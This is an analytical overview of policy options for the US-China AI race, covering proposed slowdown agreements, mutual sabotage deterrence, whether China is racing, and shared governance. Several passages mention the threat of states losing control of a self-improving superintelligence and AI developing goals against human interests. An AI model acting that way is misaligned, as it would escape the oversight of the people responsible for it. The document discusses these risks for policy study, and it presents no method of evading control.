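- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
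- The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists, in order of difficulty, several possible agreements that Amodei suggests for the third step. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require governments to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side with its deterrent, and argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would reduce strategic advantage only a little.

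His competitors responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would adopt it. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public on the day the essay appeared. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier.

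Executives who agree to slow down give up little until one of them has to delay a product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's criticism of the commercial race but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. ABC News named pushback from President Trump as one of the obstacles to a slowdown, along with profit and competition from abroad.

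The Chinese government attacked the essay. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted three researchers who took the same view. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

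Xiang's description is fair. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". But the ministry's complaint was about American control of technology, so we can't tell from it whether Beijing would reject a speed limit that came without chip controls.

### Does the plan depend on China?

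Amodei has since restated the step involving China without making the other steps depend on it. In the first essay he said that the steps need not happen strictly in order. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers people who worry about China by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei backs three bills intended to hold China back.

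In the follow-up essay, he also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using any significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

### What slowing alone would cost

The usual objection is that a country that slows down alone gives away its lead. Amodei's waiting period is a useful test because the AI Futures Project has estimated its effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second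 by about four, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, so they are only a rough guide.

If China didn't slow down too, a delay of two to five months could use up much of the American lead, which Anthropic put at several months or more. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than such a delay. If he is right, a country can't slow down enough on its own without falling behind, and only an agreement would give it the time it needs.

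Lifland still wants the United States to move first. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research and go as slowly as it could without losing. This would limit the damage from misjudging China but not eliminate it, because American officials would have to recognise failure while they still had time to recover.

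A country can cooperate in some ways without giving up any of its lead. Rendall and colleagues observe that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share research in their September talks. But sharing safety research would not slow anyone down, and it might not be enough if alignment takes years to solve.

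### Who would gain from a pause

A pause might also help the less careful side, because a government that cheated would gain time. Rendall and colleagues describe a version of this as the "unilateralist's curse", in which several parties decide separately whether something is safe and the least cautious one determines what happens. They argue that a race has the same problem, because without an agreement the least cautious developer can go ahead openly.

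The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that nobody can check. Katzke and Futerman believe that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, and that such a project would not be part of the ordinary economy. That looks optimistic now that companies use AI agents both to serve customers and to develop the next model.

Some advocates of racing argue that a pause would waste time, because alignment researchers need powerful models both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the main arguments for racing. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks current models can teach researchers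 a great deal, so extra time would now be useful.

Two governments that both feared loss of control might still disagree about who should be ahead during the slowdown. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Plan A would let other countries catch up, whereas Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. China would have an obvious reason to prefer Plan A, but an American president would have to persuade Congress and the public to give up an advantage that the government had spent years trying to protect.

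## The case for mutual deterrence

Some people doubt that an American president will ever have to ask the public to give up the country's lead in AI, because they expect rivals to take it away. They argue that if a country tried to turn its lead into dominance, other states would sabotage its data centres. Its leaders can foresee this, so they may hold back even without a treaty. Like advocates of a lead, they accept rivalry as a fact, but they expect it to produce restraint.

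*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data.

### How the threat would work

The argument, like Katzke and Futerman's, starts with a government that sees a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. The threat exists whether the rival keeps or loses control of the system, so the government has a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

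Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. A country that began one with a lead of a few months might finish far ahead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even the country's allies would have reason for alarm, because the research would have very little human supervision.

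The strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors (nonproliferation) and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces (competitiveness). Under it, states can still compete in most uses of AI, and would sabotage only projects that could upset the balance of power.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate in steps. A state might begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Eventually it might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with small attacks gives the other side a chance to back down.

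The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, certainty about who attacked, and retaliatory forces that would survive a first strike. They think AI lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features don't matter for AI, because a saboteur acts before the rival succeeds and doesn't need to retaliate afterwards. They add that the threat of sabotage can work even when nobody can prove who carried it out, and compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

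Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that states will sabotage any bid for dominance, whatever anyone recommends. The recommendation is that governments should preserve this mutual deterrence and make it more stable by discussing red lines, allowing inspections and not fortifying their data centres. A person could accept the prediction and still want the United States to resist threats of sabotage.

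### Where the red line would be

A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows which actions would trigger a response and expects others to notice if it takes them. The others need the means and the will to respond, and the rival must believe that it will be better off if it stops. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, applies a similar checklist in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and finds that the proposal fails much of it.

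Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that AI will take over research gradually, so a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. The line also comes so late that a rival might have no time to respond if the automated research advanced fast enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have this process taking months or years.

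They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down. An invasion of Taiwan, which Abecassis uses to illustrate deterrence, would be just as obvious, though the United States won't say exactly how it would respond to one by China. Automated research would be harder to notice, because it happens inside a company and looks much like the work that came before it.

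Events in 2026 support Abecassis on this point. When Amodei's September essay described how much AI was already speeding up AI research, China complained about American hegemony but did not threaten data centres. China may be waiting until AI research is fully automated, or it may not regard the automation of AI research as a red line at all.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to see. Another line could be a cap on training runs, enforced by sabotage. Threats would then prevent countries from developing advanced AI at all, which would delay its benefits for everyone.

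### Seeing a rival cross it

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government might miss an advance that lets its rival achieve dominance, or might mistake normal activity for a threat and attack without cause. Foreign spies have to judge a rival's AI progress from outside, and even developers can't reliably predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Developers also often improve a model considerably after its main training run.

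Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help governments win the right to inspect each other's projects. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect without inspections. It might have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres, to get those inspections.

For now, espionage may be enough for states to monitor each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", which suggests that well-resourced states can find out a great deal. But deterrence then depends on companies staying insecure, while advocates of keeping a lead in AI want them to guard their models like military secrets. Delaney suggests that people who favour mutual deterrence should not aim for the highest level of security. This is awkward for the authors' own policy of nonproliferation,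 since it would be hard to leave a model open to Chinese spies while keeping it safe from everyone else. Spies or inspectors might also fail to find a secret project.

### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Engineers monitor training runs closely, and if they find interference, they can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is famous as a successful attack, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games Abecassis knows of, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects slowed but continued. He admits this is a small sample.

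Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, made a similar objection in 2025. Mazarr restates the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The three also argued that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack.

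Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that AI development is vulnerable. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. A powerful state could also interrupt a rival's supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres and the chip supply would take time and money that the rival could otherwise spend on research.

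A delay can't prevent superintelligence for good, but it might be enough for a saboteur who only wants to stop a leader from getting far ahead. If the American lead is still a matter of months, a six-month delay could remove much of it. One reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that stealing a model would also narrow the gap. If states keep up by stealing models, though, deterrence would produce two countries close to superintelligence, and both could lose control of it.

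Threatening to delay a rival's AI project is less useful than threatening to stop it. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival worse off even if it succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable. If sabotage only slows a project that promises world dominance, the threat may have to include attacks outside the AI industry, which are much more likely to lead to a wider war.

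### Whether anyone would dare

Fear of nuclear retaliation may stop a government from sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres, even if it is able to. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The United States might also not take China seriously, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action.

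Deterrence also faces a political obstacle, because governments regard AI training as a normal commercial activity and missile strikes on data centres as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The RAND researchers complain that threats of sabotage are coercive, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act. They also think a state can prove its resolve by escalating in small steps.

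The leading country could instead prepare to resist. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might promise massive retaliation for any attack, fortify its data centres and conceal its progress so that a rival wouldn't know when or where to strike. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear red lines. This strategy would still allow for the American victory that Aschenbrenner wants.

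### What a state would get for stopping

Deterrence also requires a promise that a rival will suffer less if it complies with a threat, since otherwise it has no reason to comply. The RAND researchers saw this as a serious weakness, because a country seeking superintelligence would lose about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. It might as well continue and hope to get there first.

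Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply to the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and let the rival use safer ones. If the rival fortified its project and refused to negotiate, others would at least learn what it intended. This seems a good answer for a country that would be content with slower progress and rough equality, but Abecassis doubts that either the United States or China would be.

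A state that sabotages its rivals' AI projects would also have to restrain its own. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacked American projects while expanding its own. But he thinks a China frightened enough to take such risks would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. The outcome would resemble an agreed slowdown, and each side would want to verify that the other was complying. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome this. They see deterrence as a way to reach an enforceable agreement, because states rarely accept inspections without a strong reason.

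Delaney has tried to quantify the whole argument, with China as the country carrying out the sabotage. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give deterrence about a 25% chance of working roughly as predicted. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who recommends the strategy has to accept some risk of that outcome.

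### Preventive attack

Strategists usually distinguish a pre-emptive attack, on an enemy about to strike, from a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage pre-emption, but an attack on an unfinished AI project would usually be preventive. The main danger in their strategy is that a state will make such an attack too early, by mistake, or on a scale that starts a war.

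Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) on the history of such attacks. Copeland argues that the states most likely to start a major war are militarily strong but expect a steep decline. Germany in 1914 had a formidable army and feared that Russia would soon overtake it. An intelligence explosion in the United States could put China in a similar position, and an American government that saw China about to pull ahead might reason the same way. Russia may fit Copeland's description best, since it has a huge nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

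States have also held back from preventive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive action against the Soviet Union before it had the atomic bomb, and that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, although neither target yet had nuclear weapons and everyone knew what the bomb could do. Attacking China's or America's AI programme today would mean attacking a nuclear power over a technology whose military value nobody has yet demonstrated.

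The likelihood of such an attack depends largely on what leaders believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version, reports that the risk is highest when leaders believe in very powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues suspect that most policymakers would currently dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack but also less likely to prepare for a loss of control.

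This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn governments about AI. Import AI asks whether it is better to inform leaders fully or to say little and hope that the transition goes smoothly. Fear of superintelligence may make China more willing to negotiate, as advocates of an agreement hope, but it also gives a government that can't get an agreement a stronger reason to attack. A warning is therefore safer if it comes with an offer to negotiate.

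Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. States would have reasons to attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and clear rules for escalation would make a panicked attack less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, agree that a race would also raise the risk of escalation. But they expect any deterrence regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to carry out. They also warn that under any such regime someone may miss the message and cross a line by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only for some years of stability, until states can move to a system they can verify. Their reply shows that deterrence may be safer than an uncontrolled race, but not that it is safer than an agreement without threats.

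### Taiwan

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even if AI did not exist. The Chinese government claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war, partly because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan.

Mutual deterrence adds to the danger over Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja list the supply of chips among the points where a state could disrupt a rival's AI, and American companies depend on Taiwan for much of that supply. If China wanted to slow American AI, it might consider blockading the island before it considered bombing data centers in Virginia or Texas. The United States would have trouble telling whether China wanted to stop a dangerous AI project or take Taiwan, and might respond as if the goal were to take Taiwan.

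A territorial war over Taiwan could also turn into a war over superintelligence. Delaney points out that if fighting had already broken out there, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less extreme. The attacker would have less to lose, and there would be much less hope that small acts of sabotage would leave time to negotiate.

### Resilience instead of threats

In 2026, RAND researchers proposed alternatives that rely on making attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without slowing its progress. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He doesn't expect promises to be enough, so he would also improve intelligence on Chinese AI, keep the United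 States from falling far behind, and protect society against AI-enabled attacks.

Part of Mazarr's plan is to hide, disperse and fortify the American AI industry so that nobody could hope to disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend the opposite, that projects remain visible and vulnerable so that rivals can stop them. Mazarr argues that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, and that constant threats to strike first would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

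The choice depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others, so that no country faces a single moment of defeat. Instead, he predicted a series of separate dangers, including AI systems causing harm on their own. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits that description, and a Chinese strike on American data centres would have been a poor response. But if an intelligence recursion gave one country an overwhelming advantage within months, the defences Mazarr recommends would make it harder to stop that country, or to shut down an AI system it could no longer control.

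## The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

A fourth camp doubts that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Mutual deterrence assumes that the United States and China each fear the other will do so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, takes a similar view in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, collects essays against the idea of a two-sided arms race.

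People who make this case accept that China and the United States compete over AI, but they think China mainly wants to get AI into its factories, hospitals and offices. Some of them think this will matter more than having the best model for a few months.

### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies useful in almost every industry, such as steam power, electricity and computers, change the balance of power over decades. He argues that the country that gains most is the one that adopts them most widely, even if others invented them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it had many mechanical engineers who could put new machine tools to use. In the 1980s Japan was ahead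 in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

If AI is a technology of this kind, engineers, electricity and willing customers matter much more than a lead of a few months. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's top economic planning body has made the same comparison, likening AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that China wants "good enough AI" in as much of its industry as possible. He adds that a company at the top of the benchmark rankings may have spent 10 or even 100 times as much as one that catches up within weeks or months.

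But AI, unlike the electric motor, might take over the research that improves it, and the inventor's lead might then grow instead of shrinking. Graylin doubts this, because even a very intelligent system would need time to gather data and run physical experiments before it could discover anything new. Some uses of AI hardly depend on wide adoption, though. A model like Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities, could help an intelligence agency as soon as it was ready. Ding's argument therefore applies better to economic growth than to cyberattacks.

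It also offers Americans some reassurance, since Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them.

### Who promotes the story of a race

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies and investors have used the idea of a race with China. The study traces the idea from 2017 through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions to government and press reports, and notes what each speaker wanted at the time. The Transformer article, by one of the four, is based largely on this study.

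American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published its goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" as he sought billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a data scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for a bigger military AI budget, and both won large defence contracts.

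Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. The article links this thinking to Eric Schmidt, the research centres CSET and RAND, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded both centres and once gave OpenAI $30 million. It also discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.

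Companies and officials have used the race to argue for very different policies. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, and Nvidia called export controls "misguided". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies have since used the same message in election campaigns. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in the submissions from Anthropic and Google. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance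 of AI* (2026), witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 also linked the work of American AI companies to national values.

A company that convinces officials that China is a threat may gain contracts, quicker permits and lighter regulation, while the public bears most of the burden. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a "critical asset" that wins American firms their government's patronage.

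Rendall and colleagues see an older pattern here, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Snyder tried to explain why great powers have so often harmed themselves by expanding. He argued that groups that profited from arms or conquest, such as the navy and heavy industry in Germany before 1914, could join forces and exaggerate foreign threats, while the people harmed were too scattered to resist. These groups also had an advantage because they often knew more than the public about the threats they described. AI companies have a similar advantage, since officials depend on them for much of what they know about frontier AI.

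The claim that China is racing to superintelligence could still be true even if the people making it profit from it, and the Transformer article accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. Their interests also conflict. Nvidia loses sales because of the export controls that Anthropic wants, yet both companies say their policy would help the United States win. A record of public statements can't show how worried officials would have been without the lobbying, but it does give officials a good reason to check companies' claims about China against evidence from China.

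### What the Chinese government is doing

The Chinese government's plans for AI are mostly about adoption. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a chapter on computing power. Its only commitment on AGI is to "explore development paths". Even that may be a weaker commitment than it seems, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

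These priorities fit China's domestic problems. VandeHei points to a shrinking population, which makes robots attractive, and to youth unemployment of 19%. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers thought today's methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, believe that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

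Chinese spending is also much lower. Graylin puts it at $50 billion to $80 billion a year, compared with more than $1 trillion in the United States. The Chinese developer Zhipu, whose chief executive has spoken of pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Public money could narrow the gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment. But China could spend such money on factory robots instead of frontier models.

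China's use of its chips is better evidence of its intentions. A state project to build AGI would need a great deal of computing power under central control, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralize it. Graylin counts 10 or 12 Chinese models near the frontier, including one that a food delivery company trained on 50,000 Huawei chips. If Beijing thought it was in a race to superintelligence, it would probably have directed those chips to that effort.

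Chinese companies' demand for American chips is harder to interpret. Anthropic's account of smuggling and rented foreign data centres suggests that they need more computing power than they can legally buy, but they would need it to serve millions of customers even if they had no interest in superintelligence. American policy is inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues observe that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a race for world dominance.

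In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also saw none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) describes this as a challenge to American influence over the rules. A government that expected superintelligence to determine who rules the world would probably not encourage companies to give away their best models.

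But this openness may not last. Graylin says officials initially reprimanded DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, for releasing such a good model, and relented when the rest of the world reacted well. Publishing weights also makes sense for a country that is behind, because developers everywhere then help improve the models. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba already keep at least some of their models closed. The government has also told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

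China also regulates AI more heavily than many Americans assume. Graylin says the country's internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, for safety and for their political messages. The checks show that Beijing will accept some delay in return for control, though they don't limit how capable a model may be. In September 2026 the head of China's spy agency, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system. Fear of losing political control could make the government cautious about powerful AI, but also determined not to depend on anyone else's.

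### Signs of change in 2026

Chinese developers have started to talk more like American ones about AI that improves itself. At a state-backed forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the electronics company Xiaomi, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she told an audience of policymakers and investors that there was already a practical path to it. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

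In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collects these remarks and concludes that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. They might not stop at AGI, since many people expect self-improving AI to lead from AGI to superintelligence.

In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and it may reflect only the journal's view. But it weakens the argument that Chinese officials see AI only as a useful technology like electricity. A government that believed in an intelligence explosion might want to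 negotiate limits or to reach superintelligence first. VandeHei thinks both governments already believe that the country with the most powerful AI will hold power and set global standards.

It is becoming harder to infer anyone's aims from official vocabulary. In September, Trump began calling AI in general "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

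### Would China stay out of a race?

It is fairly safe to say that China had no national crash programme in 2026. Public plans can't rule out a secret project, since governments don't always announce such efforts, as with the Manhattan Project in the United States. But advanced chips are scarce enough in China that other companies would probably notice if the state diverted them to one.

China could still get close to superintelligence. American companies started racing one another without a government plan, and Chinese companies might follow them for commercial reasons. VandeHei reports a consensus among experts that the best Chinese models are about half a year behind. He thinks that if they caught up and China also learned to make better chips, it could put AI to use throughout society faster than the United States could. China's strategy of adoption would then have prepared it well to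 compete, even though it hadn't intended to race.

The value of export controls depends partly on why China isn't racing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and government policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on ever larger models. An advocate of export controls could accept this and conclude that the controls are keeping China out of the race, and that selling it more chips could bring it in. If Chinese leaders simply have other priorities, the controls do less good and are more likely to provoke them.

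China's priorities could change, and it may start racing if it thinks the United States is doing so. People who want the United States to stay ahead treat this as a reason not to rely on Chinese restraint. Their critics reply that this makes the story that China is racing self-fulfilling, because American efforts to win could draw China in. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" partly for this reason.

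There is some evidence of this effect. The Action Plan came out in July 2025, while AI experts were meeting in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said its opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Liu (2026) argues in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* that American attempts to contain China have strengthened Xi's drive for advanced technology. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links the chip restrictions to China's progress with models that need less computing power. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan.

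Most of these examples concern chip controls, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of rhetoric alone. American companies would probably keep building more powerful models even if nobody in Washington mentioned China, and Chinese leaders would notice the results. Changing the rhetoric would therefore remove only some of the pressure on China to race, but it would still make it harder for American companies to use China as an argument against regulation at home.

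The best evidence of China's intentions, for a government that has to plan without knowing them, will be actions that require Beijing to give something up. These could include taking chips away from companies and pooling them, stopping the publication of model weights, or cutting leading Chinese researchers off from foreign colleagues. The travel advice is a small step of this kind.

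## The case for shared governance and shared gains

Most governments have no frontier AI company to speed up or slow down, but they will have to live with the results whether the United States and China race, reach a deal or threaten each other's data centres. The states and scholars in the fifth camp object to this.

China makes the objection through an official programme, in the name of developing countries. Middle powers and poorer states make it for their own reasons. They want access to the best models, some of the revenue and a vote on the rules. China's programme would give them some of this, but very little revenue.

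### China's programme

In 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. It holds that each state should decide for itself how to use AI, and that AI should be a global public good under the UN framework. In July 2026, 29 countries met in Shanghai to found an institution with similar principles, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight more that joined soon afterwards. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

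Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. None of the 37 countries on SESEC's list belongs to the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. India also stayed out, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* notes.

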